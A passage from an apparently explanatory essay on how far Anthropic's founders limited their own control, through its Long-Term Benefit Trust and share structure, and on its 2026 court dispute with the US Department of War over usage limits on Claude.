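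*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an older way for investors to overrule the trust. It required the consent of a large majority of shareholders, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried considers this "kill switch" the best feature of the design, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. That is reassuring for someone worried about investors' money, but it is a weakness for someone who wants the trust to stop a profitable but dangerous project.

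Fried also said in June 2026 that nobody had yet tested the arrangement. The trust and the founders have had no public dispute since then. The trust's four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They are well known in their own right, which might make them harder to pressure. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

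Anthropic's founders could have kept the right to elect the whole board, but they shared it with a trust, and no investor is known to have forced them to. That is probably the closest any leading AI developer has come to voluntarily surrendering control. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, but they have kept a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the special founders' share would let each of them keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98 percent of their shares.

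That share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder. These rules are more like a king arranging his succession than abdicating, because they mostly limit people who will run the company later.

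### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tested a different kind of limit. Anthropic let the department use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion.

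Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one on September 25, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

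Anthropic tried to limit what a government could do with AI, and it could enforce that limit only by refusing to supply its products on other terms. When it refused, the government removed its products. Other developers could take its place, and Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA notes in an abstract posted on LexBlog that OpenAI did not visibly resist the government's demands. Competition stops any one developer from gaining unchecked power, but it also lets a government easily work around one developer's refusal.

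Goldblatt attributes the difference between the two companies to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", since OpenAI had the more elaborate rules for protecting its mission. This is some evidence that character matters, but the companies also had different customers, investors and staff, and Anthropic may have expected its refusal to please some of its own. Anthropic could also survive the cost. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November. Refusing to help someone else gain power is admirable if the reasons are good, but it is different from giving up one's own power.

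The Pentagon faced a limit too, because a company could take it to court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is Anthropic's description, and judges could still narrow the secretary's power.

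In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably take Anthropic's case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The decision will also affect whether AI systems can serve as a check by refusing orders. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority in the September ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs that ability to build a model that refuses unlawful orders. If the ruling stands, companies that want military contracts will have a strong reason to offer models that let the customer decide which orders are lawful.
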